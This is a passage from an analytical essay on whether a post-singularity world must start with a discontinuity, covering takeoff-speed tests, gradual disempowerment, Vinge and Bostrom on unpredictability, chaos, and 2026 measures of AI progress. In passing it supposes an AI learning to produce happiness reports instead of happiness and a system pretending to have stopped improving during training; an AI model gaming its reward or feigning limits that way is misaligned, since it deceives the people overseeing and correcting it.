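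Some of GATE's results are hard to believe. On its default settings, the world would have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, when a plan to spend $500 billion looked enormous, and output would grow by 23 percent in 2027. Potlogea and Ho call that growth rate extremely unlikely. But the model could also underestimate growth, because it leaves out AI's ability to speed up progress in other technologies. The technical paper explains that adding this effect would often make growth hyperbolic, which the model's method of calculation could not easily handle.

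Epoch AI recommends treating the results as a qualitative picture, which seems right. The model shows that explosive growth can follow from ordinary economic assumptions if spending can multiply the workforce, but it does not show that such a workforce could do physical work like fixing a roof.

Fast growth would not necessarily make most people richer. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025) summarises simulations by the economists Korinek and Suh in which AI automates all work within twenty years. Growth rises about tenfold, to 18 percent a year, while wages fall by around 85 percent. If full automation takes only five years, output doubles every four years. That economy would not seem ordinary to shareholders or to people living on wages, though their experiences of it would be very different.

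### Christiano's test for a gradual takeoff

Paul Christiano's well-known definition of a slow takeoff also uses a four-year doubling of output. In his 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds", he proposed that a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, and fast otherwise.

Even the "slow" case, in which output doubles in four years, requires growth of about 19 percent a year, roughly six times the recent world average. The whole world would be growing faster than the East Asian economies did at their peak. This would be a huge break from the trend of the past 150 years, though not a jump.

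Even growth towards infinity can pass the test. On a simple hyperbola, a four-year doubling is followed by a two-year doubling and then a one-year doubling. The fast version of Jones and Tonetti's model behaves roughly like this. The test therefore separates growth with some warning from growth with almost none, and either kind of takeoff could transform the world.

Christiano expected that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI system, somebody will build a slightly less capable one that already has large effects. Ordinary life could therefore end without a sudden break, since a gradual takeoff would make the world stop looking ordinary before superintelligence arrived. Life could stay familiar until the last moment if the takeoff were sudden.

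### Losing influence by small steps

Output could also grow at an ordinary rate while people lost control of how the world is run. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue this in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), the best-known account of people handing over decisions bit by bit. They start from the fact that institutions need people. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, companies need workers and customers, and a culture needs people to create it and pass it on. This dependence gives people influence beyond what they get from voting or shopping, because an institution that treats them too badly stops working.

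As AI takes over more of the work, institutions depend on people less. A company that keeps human staff where AI is cheaper loses business to one that does not, and a government that restricts AI may worry about falling behind its rivals. Losses of human influence can reinforce one another, for example when companies with hardly any employees use their profits to lobby for laws that suit them. This can happen without any AI system disobeying an instruction, and each step may seem sensible to the people who take it. Kulveit and colleagues fear that people would eventually lose too much influence to win it back.

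More saw a superintelligence's need for human cooperation as a reason to expect slower change. Kulveit and colleagues in effect ask what happens as that need disappears. The bottlenecks that keep the world looking ordinary also give people bargaining power, and Jones and Tonetti's weak-links model implies that they protect labour's income too. In the model, nearly all income eventually goes to labour if some essential tasks always require people, but all of it goes to the owners of capital if machines can do everything.

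Critics question whether people would let this happen. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubted the scenario was plausible if developers could make each AI system do what its designers intended at little extra cost. With AI advisers that worked in their interest, people could foresee the danger and act on it while they still owned property and had votes. AI as Normal Technology offers another reason for doubt: AI has its effects when people deploy it, so slow adoption gives individuals, companies and governments many chances to change course.

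These objections are strongest for people who still have something to bargain with. Good advice is less useful to someone whose labour nobody needs and who owns very little. Governments funded by oil instead of taxes offer a partial comparison, because they often pay less attention to what their citizens want. Norway is an exception, but it was already a stable democracy when it found its oil.

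## Whether a discontinuity has to be unpredictable

People can resist a gradual loss of influence only if they can see where it leads, and many writers on the singularity think nobody can predict what comes after it. A common objection based on this belief is that if a post-singularity world has to begin with a discontinuity, and discontinuities make the future unknowable, nobody can know anything about that world, including whether it would differ from today's. The objection fails if people can foresee a discontinuity and at least some of what follows it.

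### The case for a link

The case for unpredictability rests on intelligence, not on the shape of any curve. Vinge held that people cannot foresee what minds smarter than their own will do. Yudkowsky set out the strong version of this claim in a 2007 essay published by MIRI, an AI safety institute, and attributed it to Vinge's school rather than his own. In this version, a person would have to play chess at the level of the program Deep Blue to know where it would move. By the same reasoning, a future shaped by smarter-than-human minds is "absolutely unpredictable".

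The computer scientist Yampolskiy (2019) turned this into a short proof in *Unpredictability of AI*. Anyone who could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions could make the same decisions, and so would be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so no person could accurately predict its decisions.

The proof concerns only precise and consistent prediction of specific actions, and Yampolskiy grants that people may still do better than chance. It also assumes that predicting a mind requires thinking as well as that mind does, but an engineer might predict a program's next output by running a copy first. The proof does not depend on a discontinuity, since it would apply equally to a superintelligence that developed over two centuries in steps too small for anyone to notice. Something like this happened in chess, where the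 best programs' ratings climbed fairly steadily for decades until grandmasters could no longer anticipate their moves.

The futurist David Wood still includes both ideas in his definition. In Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, he describes an unprecedented radical discontinuity in human history that is set off by AIs far more intelligent than humans, lasts a decade at most, and has outcomes that are "practically impossible to foresee". Wood insists that all four elements matter, so he presumably does not think a discontinuity guarantees unforeseeable outcomes, since that would make the last element redundant. Eden, by contrast, explains the discontinuity itself through the event horizon, which makes the link between discontinuity and unpredictability true by definition.

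Wood knows that unforeseeable outcomes are hard to reconcile with his call for urgent action, and he answers with an example. A terrorist has connected a nuclear bomb to a trigger that depends on radioactive decay. Nobody can predict when the bomb will explode or what legislators will do afterwards, but anyone can predict that the explosion will be devastating and that people will argue about it on social media.

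This is a good defence of urgency, but it undermines the definition, because devastation is an outcome that people can foresee. Wood also expects that once superintelligence has emerged, "matters will be out of human hands", which is a fairly specific forecast about the world afterwards.

### Bostrom's three meanings

The fullest debate on this question took place in 1998. Hanson recounts in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea, and 13 did. Vinge replied to them, and an open discussion followed for two weeks that September on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technology. Vinge noticed that these commentators mostly doubted that superhuman minds would be unknowable, whereas people in his earlier conversations had mostly doubted that anyone could build a mind equal to a human one.

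Tyler's *The Singularity is Nonsense* quotes a passage in which Bostrom pointed out that "the singularity" had at least three meanings. "Verticality" is a point at which technology develops extremely fast. "Superintelligence" is the creation of superhuman AI. "Unpredictability" is a point beyond which people can foresee nothing, except perhaps what follows from the laws of physics.

Vinge seemed to believe that technology would take off, that superintelligence would arrive, and that the result would be unpredictable. Bostrom asked what people would say if the first two happened but the result was predictable. They could say that there had been no singularity, or that there had been one and Vinge had been wrong about its nature. Bostrom considered this choice purely verbal. On the factual question, he was "not at all sure" that the result would be unpredictable even if the first two happened.

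He also noticed how strong the claim is. It implies that people know little about the post-singularity world and cannot find out more. Nobody would then have a reason to try to make the singularity go well, since nobody could tell which present actions would help. The claim could still be true despite this unwelcome consequence, but people cannot consistently urge careful preparation while claiming to know nothing about what it would achieve.

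A year earlier, in the mailing-list message *Re: Black Goo*, Bostrom (1997) had argued that if the singularity is the point past which prediction becomes meaningless, then whether it occurs depends on who is predicting. It would not occur for Bostrom if he found a way to make some meaningful prediction about the future of intelligence, even if change accelerated immensely and computing power exploded. Two people could therefore live through the same events, and only one of them would have gone through a singularity. This makes a prediction horizon a poor candidate for something that a transformed world has to begin with, because the world can change in the same way whether or not anyone foresaw it.

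Vinge agreed that a person who became more than human would more properly see the singularity as a horizon, but he still preferred the word "singularity", partly because "horizon" reminded him of earlier technological changes that human minds had been flexible enough to absorb. He expected the coming change to be about as large as the difference between a chimpanzee and a human.

### How Bostrom's predictions hold up

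Bostrom gave examples of what people might foresee. One was that a superintelligence would spread through space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. The likely reason is that almost any ambitious goal takes matter and energy, even an absurd one. (Bostrom imagined a superintelligence whose only purpose was to turn the universe into as many park benches as possible.)

Unless relativity is wrong, nothing that leaves the earth can be more than fifty light years away fifty years after launch, which sets an upper limit on this expansion. Whether the expansion would happen at all is less certain. Astronomers have not seen such a wave coming from another civilization, which is some evidence that superintelligences are rare or that some of them do not expand. The evidence is weak, because a wave moving at nearly the speed of light would arrive soon after the first light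 from it. The forecast also depends partly on choices that nobody has made yet. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* includes the allocation of resources beyond the earth among the issues that will need norms, laws and institutions. If such rules worked, they would determine who expanded and how.

Bostrom also expected that if several independent agents competed, economic rationality would make some of their behaviour predictable. This seems right. If electricity is much cheaper in one place than another, competing systems that need computing power will tend to move there, and those that stay away will fall behind. But rationality alone doesn't determine what an agent wants. Competition narrows the possibilities because agents whose goals get in the way of survival lose out. The prediction therefore fails if the agents merge, agree not to compete, or leave one agent in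 charge. Bostrom suspected that there might not be several competitors.

His most ambitious suggestion was that forecasters could ask what the most influential people are likely to value when the first superintelligence appears. A superintelligence would have great power to make the world fit its values, and it would get those values from the people who built it. Each plausible set of values defines a "track", a course of development that leads to the state of the world that best satisfies them.

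This could produce detailed forecasts, but only if the builders instil their values without serious error. Bostrom acknowledged that they might fail but largely set the possibility aside, writing that without such a mistake the superintelligence will have its creators' values. That is nearly true by definition, so the forecast depends on how likely the mistake is. Yampolskiy notes that developers may know a system's goal only in abstract terms, such as making the world better. Suppose they want people to be happy and train a system on what people report about their happiness. The system may learn to produce reports of happiness without making people happy. A forecaster who understood the developers' values perfectly would then wrongly predict a happy world.

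The uncertainties also compound. If a forecaster is 80 percent sure which group will build the first superintelligence, 80 percent sure what that group would want, and 80 percent sure that it would succeed in giving the superintelligence the same goals, the forecaster should be only about 51 percent sure of the result. Even if the forecaster is right about the goals, it might be hard, as Bostrom conceded, to work out what a universe arranged to contain as much pleasure as possible would look like, or what living in it would be like.

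So the prediction about values is conditional and fragile. It would still be much better than nothing, because a forecaster who can narrow the future to a few possible paths has not reached a prediction horizon.

The physicist Michael Nielsen, another of the thirteen, thought it "ridiculous" to claim that nobody could make useful predictions about a world dominated by AI. He proposed starting with what could not happen. For example, no AI will send signals faster than light if current physics is correct. In 1982 physicists proved from facts known since the 1920s that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, so people can discover limits on future technology without knowing what the technology will be. Nielsen was unsure whether anyone could say much about future social, political and economic institutions. This is a large gap, since most people care more about whether they will have a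 job or a vote than about physical limits on technology.

### Vinge's milder claim

Hanson criticized the comparison behind the strong claim, that humans would understand superhuman minds no better than goldfish understand humans. He thought goldfish fail mainly because they seem incapable of any abstract thought. Humans can reason about abstractions, use language and study minds scientifically, so they should be able to understand much about minds more capable than theirs. Groups of people already manage systems too complex for any member to grasp alone. Hanson expected our view of the future to fade "into a fog of possibilities, as usual", rather than end at a sharp horizon.

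He also asked Vinge to rebuke fans who scolded others for trying to analyse the post-singularity world. He cited Sandberg's complaint that the appeal to unknowability ends "all further inquiry", much as an appeal to the will of God does. A belief can discourage research and still be true, but that effect is a good reason to ask for strong evidence before accepting that research is pointless. Vinge did not claim to have such evidence.

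In his reply, Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. He reduced his position to two claims: that superhuman intelligence seemed likely to become possible if technical progress continued for a few more years, and that its existence would lead to forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He called the milder claim "still very credible". His intuition still favoured the strong version, but over the previous five or ten years he had found more level-headed views increasingly plausible. He suggested that the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person, with extraordinarily good intuition underneath, and that people can imagine such a creature fairly well.

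Vinge said that he enjoyed speculating about superhumans, and that such speculation would be a matter of life and death if the takeoff was slow. He explained that he chose the word "singularity" for a place where a simple, smooth model fails and people need a more complicated description. On that reading, forecasters have to find a better model, which is hard but not hopeless.

Hanson had little objection to the milder wording and focused on timing instead. He wrote that most thoughtful people would accept that their descendants might become very hard to imagine after another billion years of technical progress. He considered Vinge's view radical because it claimed that this would probably happen within a few years of superhuman AI, which would itself appear within decades. Hanson also questioned whether faster thinking would speed up progress that much. He argued that economic growth had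 accelerated enormously over the past hundred thousand years without any change in the speed of brains, and that computers had become far faster over the past century without much effect on growth.

Faster change can explain much of what seemed to be a special kind of ignorance about the future. A forecaster who can see about thirty years ahead at the normal pace of change can see only three years ahead if everything happens ten times as fast. The forecast covers fewer years because more happens in each year, even though there is no new obstacle to prediction.

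Later that month, Vinge told the list that his two statements left the form of the post-human environment "not at all specified or restricted". He called it foolish to rank scenarios by likelihood but ranked some anyway, putting a very hard takeoff first and no singularity second. Hanson gave up on his focused discussion. Lorrey (1998), in *Re: Singularity: Vinge responds*, quotes him as conceding that Vinge seemed to mean just that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". In the terms used here, that is a forecast of a historical break without a prediction horizon.

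### Foreseeable jumps and unforeseeable smooth change

Whatever Vinge meant, simpler cases show that discontinuity and unpredictability are separate. Swedes drove on the left until five in the morning on 3 September 1967, when they switched to the right. The share of traffic keeping to the right jumped from almost zero to almost 100 percent without passing through the values between. Swedes knew the date in advance, because parliament had decided on the change in 1963.

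Larger changes can also follow a schedule. Britain and China agreed in 1984 that Hong Kong would pass to China on 1 July 1997, and it did, at midnight. But nobody in 1984 could have said what the city would be like in 2020. With Wood's bomb, by contrast, people know the effect but not the date.

Anyone who extrapolates only from a quantity's past will miss a break in its trend, which may be why discontinuity and unpredictability seem to belong together. But forecasters can use other information. Anyone who read a Swedish newspaper in 1966 knew that the country would soon switch to driving on the right, even though a chart of past driving habits gave no hint of it.

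Smooth change can be unpredictable too. In 1963 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published three equations for a drastically simplified atmosphere, a layer of fluid warmed from below. The three quantities in them vary smoothly and never jump. The equations also leave nothing to chance, so the exact present state fixes the whole future. But nobody can measure a state exactly, and small errors grow exponentially. Angelidis, Makris and colleagues (2025), in *How Far Can We Trust Chaos?*, give a formula for how long a forecast stays useful:

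T = (1/λ) × ln(E/e)

Here e is the initial error, E is the largest error the forecaster will accept, and λ is the rate at which errors grow. *Lyapunov exponents in constrained and unconstrained ordinary differential equations* gives λ as about 0.905 for the Lorenz system, so errors double roughly every 0.77 time units. (These are the model's units, not hours or days.) An error of one in a million grows to full size after about twenty doublings, and the forecast is then no better than a guess.

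| Error at the start, as a share of full size | Time units until the error is full size |
|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 7.6 |
| One in a million | 15.3 |
| One in a billion | 22.9 |
| One in a trillion | 30.5 |

These figures are approximate because errors grow more slowly as they near full size. Still, measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only 7.6 units. Forecasts based on cruder information reach their limit much sooner. *Time-Lagged Recurrence* (2024), which estimates predictability from a system's recorded behaviour, finds that the Lorenz system as a whole loses predictability after a little over two units.

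Even the jumps of a chaotic system can be perfectly predictable. The logistic map is a simple rule that turns one number between 0 and 1 into the next, skipping the values in between. Ordinary computation follows the true sequence for only about 3.3 steps per decimal digit of precision. Angelidis and colleagues found a way to calculate the sequence from an exactly known starting point without errors building up, which makes the jumps predictable indefinitely.

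Scientists can still describe the Lorenz system with probabilities beyond the point where detailed forecasts fail. They know which region it will stay in and roughly how often it will visit each part, much as anyone knows that January in Stockholm will be cold. The example therefore shows that smooth change can make detailed forecasts worthless, but not that it can rule out all prediction.

Tyler applies this idea to the future as a whole. Some things are unpredictable over a few seconds and others are highly predictable over billions of years, so foresight does not break down at any one date. He seems right that there is no single date, which agrees with Hanson's fog. He is less convincing when he blames the limits on chaos alone. Forecasters also fail because they don't know what others will invent. Even in a calm and regular world, someone in 1850 who could fully describe a transistor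 would already have done most of the inventor's work.

### Knowing the outcome but not the route

To fully predict an invention or a chess master's moves, predictors would have to solve the problem themselves. But people who cannot predict the master's moves can often predict that the master will win.

*Vingean uncertainty*, a page from the online encyclopedia Arbital, explains this with a thought experiment. A person is playing chess against Deep Blue, which has twenty legal moves. The person can't tell which move it will make, so they give each one a probability of 5 percent. An imaginary program called RandomBlue picks its moves at random, using the probabilities the person would assign to Deep Blue's moves. At every turn, the person's forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, but the expected result of the game is very different. A strange move by Deep Blue probably means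 that its search has found an advantage, whereas a strange move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

Forecasts of the outcome can be very reliable. *generalisation isn't actually that important*, a forum post about the chess program Stockfish, gives its rating as 3,700, compared with a human record of 2,882. In theory, that makes the odds about 100 to 1 against Magnus Carlsen at his best. The post also argues that it is easy to construct positions that people evaluate more accurately than Stockfish does, so the winner can evidently be predicted even when the program is not better at everything.

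Deep Blue chooses its moves because of where they lead, so the result stays the same while the moves vary with the circumstances. Similarly, the owner of a thermostat can predict that the room will be at 20 degrees tomorrow evening without knowing when the heating will come on.

People may recognize some of the means even when they don't know the goal. *Vingean uncertainty* describes a hypothetical case in which people find a giant alien machine. Its superconducting cables would suggest that it was built to move electrical energy efficiently, even if nobody knew what the energy was for. Bostrom uses similar reasoning to forecast expansion into space, because energy and matter are useful for so many purposes.

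But chess is easier to predict than the world because it has fixed rules, two players, and a known goal. It is much less clear what winning would mean for a superintelligence, or whether it would have an opponent. If a single system had a known goal and enough power, the distant outcome might be easier to predict than the next step. If thousands of systems pursued different goals, their combined effect might be more like the weather, where tomorrow is easier to predict than next month. Vinge's milder claim is most plausible in the second case.

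The physicist James Clerk Maxwell described a case between these two in an 1873 essay that Transpolitica quotes. He called points where a tiny influence has enormous effects "singular points", and gave the example of a rock balanced on a mountainside. If the rock sits exactly on the ridge between two valleys, an imperceptible push decides which way it rolls, so its path is impossible to predict. Wood uses this to show how uncertain the singularity is. But the rock's motion is continuous, and an observer who can't tell which valley it will end up in can still be confident that it won't stay on the ridge.

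### What the counterargument proves

The objection to requiring a discontinuity is that the requirement would defeat itself if a discontinuity made everything after it unknowable. A world is post-singularity because it has been transformed, but in that case nobody could know that the transformation had happened.

The examples of Swedish traffic, the transfer of Hong Kong and the chess games show that a discontinuity does not always make what follows unknowable, and that people can often foresee the general result of a process whose details they cannot follow. Someone can therefore think that a post-singularity world needs a discontinuity without concluding that nothing can be known about it.

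But answering an objection to a claim is not the same as supporting the claim. A post-singularity world could begin with a foreseeable discontinuity. To show that it has to begin with a discontinuity, someone would have to rule out every continuous path to the same result.

Unpredictability does not show that a post-singularity world must begin with a discontinuity either, because continuous change can also be impossible to foresee. The Lorenz equations show this for detailed forecasts, and so does ordinary history. One argument for the strong claim of unpredictability, which Yampolskiy quotes, is that people in the tenth century could not have conceived of everything in the twentieth, although both were the same species. That is a fair reason for modesty about the future, but world output still passed through every level between its tenth-century and twentieth-century values.

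## What measurements of AI progress show about breaks and forecasts

Researchers now have several years of data on AI's abilities and costs in which to look for breaks. Most measures follow steep but fairly smooth curves. One exception is the number of famous mathematics problems solved, which rose far above any earlier level in the second half of 2026. This astonished many mathematicians, but the economy has hardly changed so far.

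### The length of tasks AI can complete

The best-known measure is the time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a system's time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the system completes in half of its attempts. METR timed skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and gave the same tasks to AI systems. A system with a five-hour horizon succeeds in about half of its attempts at tasks that take a person five hours, though it may finish much sooner.

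METR first estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, or slightly more than tripled each year. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, argued that growth had risen from threefold a year before 2024 to about tenfold, which means doubling every 3.6 months. That is a trend break, but a modest one when measured in years of earlier progress, as AI Impacts does. A year of tenfold growth equals 2.1 years of threefold growth, so it puts AI only 1.1 years ahead of the old trend.

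Whether the curve bends depends partly on how its vertical axis is scaled. METR's method assumes that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) dropped that assumption and recalculated the horizons of 26 systems on 228 tasks. It found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. A system that improved at a constant rate would show rapid growth in its horizon up to about 30 minutes and then seem to slow down.

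Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues more broadly that no measure of AI ability has units like degrees Celsius, which represent the same amount of warming anywhere on the scale. A test can show that one system is better than another without showing how much better. If Lewis is right, we can tell whether a particular measure has jumped, but not whether ability itself has. The objection matters less for measures that people care about in their own right, such as the cost of getting a job done.

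In February 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 reached a horizon of about 12 hours, up from about five for its predecessor, which was released two and a half months earlier. But Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the newer model. That range covers everything from almost no progress over the previous model to a thirteenfold gain.

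The range is so wide because METR was running out of hard tasks. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks behind the original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less. METR has since added much longer and more open-ended ones. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

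### The cost of a given level of performance

Costs have fallen more steadily. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026, for Epoch AI) tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games over time. That cost fell by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, an OpenAI model could score 75 percent on an exam in PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

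Coarser evidence suggests that costs have fallen at about this rate since late 2021, with no sign of a break. This rate is an average, however. The cost of reaching a given score falls about 75-fold a year when AI first reaches that score, but less than fivefold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance before competition drives the price down.

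One reader objected that AI companies sell at a loss, so investors may be paying for part of the fall in prices. That is probably true of some prices, but it cannot explain most of the decline. A company that cut its price 700-fold without lowering its own costs would be giving away more than 99.8 percent of the service. Another reader noted that test scores leave out the cost of checking the work before anyone relies on it, which may fall much more slowly. This objection seems more serious for predicting when AI will change ordinary jobs.

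A steadily falling cost can also cross a threshold, as the error rate did in the hospital example. Suppose AI can do a job for $1,000 and a person can do it for $50. If the AI's cost falls 13-fold a year, it will be about $77 after one year and $6 after two. An employer who simply chose the cheaper option would switch from the person to the AI early in the second year.

### The surge in solved mathematics problems

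The clearest candidate for a large break is in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) looks at the 100 open problems that papers mention most often. Thirty-two of them were solved in the six months before December 2026, during a wave of results from AI. That is more than were solved from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the previous high for a single year was four.

Mentions measure a problem's fame, not its difficulty or importance. Fame is still useful here because many capable people have usually tried and failed to solve a famous problem. The surge also appears in a list compiled differently, ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), which ranks problems by importance using AI models that compare them two at a time. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that a single OpenAI release on 6 October 2026 included proofs for 90 of those 500.

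That release covered 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems OpenAI had given an unreleased model. The company described 63 percent of them as fully solved and had settled special cases of another 27 percent. On average, each result took about as much computing as three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro use, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate cost $100 to $1,000.

Counterexamples to other people's conjectures, which computers have long been good at finding, made up only 21 percent of the model's 372 results. djbinder found that, among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results and a quarter of people's results over the previous decade.

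The Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics, was also proved on 20 November, by Levent Alpöge of Anthropic with the help of the company's internal models.

### Whether steady progress could cause such a surge

A smooth rise in ability could produce a surge like this one if many problems were of similar difficulty. Suppose that each of the 100 problems would take an expert between 16 and 256 years, with 25 problems in each doubling of that range. An AI system starts with tasks that take an expert one hour, and the length of the tasks it can do doubles every four months. It solves none of the 100 problems for the first five years, then solves all of them over the next sixteen months, at a rate of 25 every four months. The number of solved problems departs sharply from its earlier trend, even though the system's ability has grown at the same exponential rate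 throughout.

The figures are invented, but there is good reason to expect some bunching of solutions. A list of open problems contains only what people have failed to solve, so even its easiest problems are roughly at the limit of human ability. A system below that level will solve almost nothing on the list, however quickly it is improving. Once it passes that level, it becomes able to solve many of the problems at about the same time.

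The number of results also depends on the number of attempts. OpenAI's model was given about 4,000 open problems, more than any human mathematician seriously attempts, and made progress on about 9 percent of them. At a success rate of one in a thousand, it would have produced about four results, which few people outside mathematics would have noticed. The company also decided when to publish, so the appearance of 372 results on one day doesn't show how suddenly the ability arose.

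AI's progress in mathematics also looks more like a steep slope than a jump. djbinder recounts that a few years ago people mocked leading AI models for failing to multiply numbers reliably. In the summer of 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. In 2026, AI systems solved some open problems.

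Even the proof of the Riemann hypothesis had an intermediate stage. The hypothesis concerns certain points where a function equals zero, which determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Mathematicians knew that these points lie within a vertical strip, and the hypothesis is that they all lie on its centre line. For more than a century, nobody could rule out more than a sliver at the strip's edges. In October, OpenAI's model ruled out a quarter of the strip, and the full proof came 45 days later.

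There is some evidence that AI abilities were rising faster than before, which a list of milestones cannot show. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's main finding that abilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot fully check this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

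If the estimate is right, the kind of feedback loop Good described has begun. The estimate does not yet show whether the loop is strong enough for hyperbolic growth. The table compares the size of this break with the other two.

| Measure | Earlier pace | Recent pace | Lead over the old trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of tasks AI can complete | 3 times a year | 10 times a year | 1.1 years, after one year |
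| Ability of Anthropic's models | Pace of 2024–25 | About twice that | 1 year, after one year |
| Most-discussed mathematics problems solved | Less than 1 a year | 32 in six months | Over 33 years, after six months |

AI Impacts looked for leads of more than ten years, so it would not yet count either of the first two as a break. The third exceeds ten years by any reasonable method. A modest acceleration in ability therefore coincided with an enormous one in results, as we would expect if many problems were just beyond the reach of earlier systems.

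### Calendar time and training effort

*Continuity Assumptions* uses Go programs to illustrate Kulveit's distinction between progress by date and progress by learning effort. The distinction also applies to language models, whose abilities had seemed to leap during training.

Suppose a model's score rises by one point whenever its developer doubles the computing used in training. The developer normally doubles its computing once a year, but one year it opens a huge data center and uses 16 times as much as the year before. The score rises by four points that year instead of one. The scores break from their trend when plotted by date but stay on the same straight line when plotted against the number of doublings.

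The faster growth in task length may be partly of this kind. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that this growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, with rewards for success) took up a sizable share of computing spending. The reasoning is presumably that a company can quickly multiply a small budget item but not a large one.

New models also reach the public all at once. On the day Anthropic released Opus 4.6, the longest measured time horizon of any public model rose from about 5 hours to about 12. For users, that was a jump even in the strict sense, though inside the company the model had presumably passed through intermediate levels as it trained.

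In a comment on Kulveit's essay, a reader asked whether the distinction has any practical value. If a new method took an AI system from the level of a preschooler to superintelligence in 24 hours, its progress would be continuous, but nobody would have time to learn from the stages in between. Kulveit answered that the developers would still control the training and could stop it near the human level if they were watching. Another reader doubted this because a system might pretend to have stopped improving. A third suggested that a continuous change is effectively discontinuous once it happens faster than people can respond.

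That third suggestion seems right for most practical purposes, and the answer then depends on who has to respond. A company can pause a training run within hours, but a university department needs years to rethink how it trains mathematicians, so the events of 2026 were effectively a jump for the department.

Like Christiano, Kulveit expected continuous progress to make the world strange sooner than a sudden leap would, although people usually associate smooth progress with the world staying normal.

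### What forecasters expected

Smooth trends have surprised even people who follow them closely. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted AI's time horizon on software tasks at the end of the year. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours. She suspected that progress had sped up, so she forecast 24 hours, with an 80 percent chance that it would be below about 40.

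The estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6 came within weeks. By early March, Cotra no longer found it plausible that AI would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks in December, and her new guess was over 100 hours. She also wondered whether the measure would still be meaningful for such long tasks, since a project that takes one person several months is often a set of shorter tasks that a team could divide up.

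Her first forecast depended mainly on which past period she extrapolated from. From a starting point of five hours, doubling every seven months gives about 16 hours after a year, and doubling every four months gives 40. Both extrapolations assume smooth exponential growth, so a forecaster can be right that the curve is smooth and still be wrong by a large factor within a year.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* from METR's assessment that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of this at under 4 percent. Their 2025 scenario had included a similar speed-up, dated only five months later than it apparently happened. The scenario was closer to events than the more recent model, though one success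 does not show that writing scenarios is a better way to forecast.

Mathematicians' expectations seem to have been further off. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected responses in the days after OpenAI's October release. Tim Santens had considered the result on the Riemann strip "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer was stunned that the model had used one of his favourite techniques to solve two seemingly unrelated problems. Leech and colleagues quote another mathematician, Calegari, who wrote that nobody had imagined proving the strip result without also proving the Riemann hypothesis.

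These reactions are good evidence that the mathematicians were surprised, but weaker evidence about forecasting, because the mathematicians chose to write in and had not put probabilities on the result beforehand. Many may never have considered the question. Their expertise was also of limited help, since they could know why a problem is hard for people without knowing when a machine would solve it.

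### The effect on the economy so far

The American economy shows much less change. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's large model of the economy to estimate what would have happened without the boom in data centers. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centers had risen above its earlier trend by 1.3 percent of GDP, but he estimates that this had raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent, or roughly eight weeks of ordinary growth. Most of the money went to imported equipment, which does not add to American output. Including the rise in share prices that came with the boom, the estimated gain was about 0.6 percent.

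These figures measure the effect of building data centers, not of using the AI that runs in them. Furman also sees some signs that AI has made workers more productive, but calls them "debatable and not large". Federal Reserve staff economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) reached a similar view in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*. They found that most firms used AI only lightly or not at all, that its effects on employment were small and mixed, and that the recent rise in productivity growth had mostly begun before generative AI. They finished most of their work in June, before the surge in mathematics.

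GDP barely moved, but some of its components changed a lot. Spending on data centers and their equipment is now about 2.5 percent of GDP, while other private investment has shrunk. Spending on nonresidential construction other than data centers and power fell by 13 percent in a year, so people who build offices may have experienced a slump during the data center boom.

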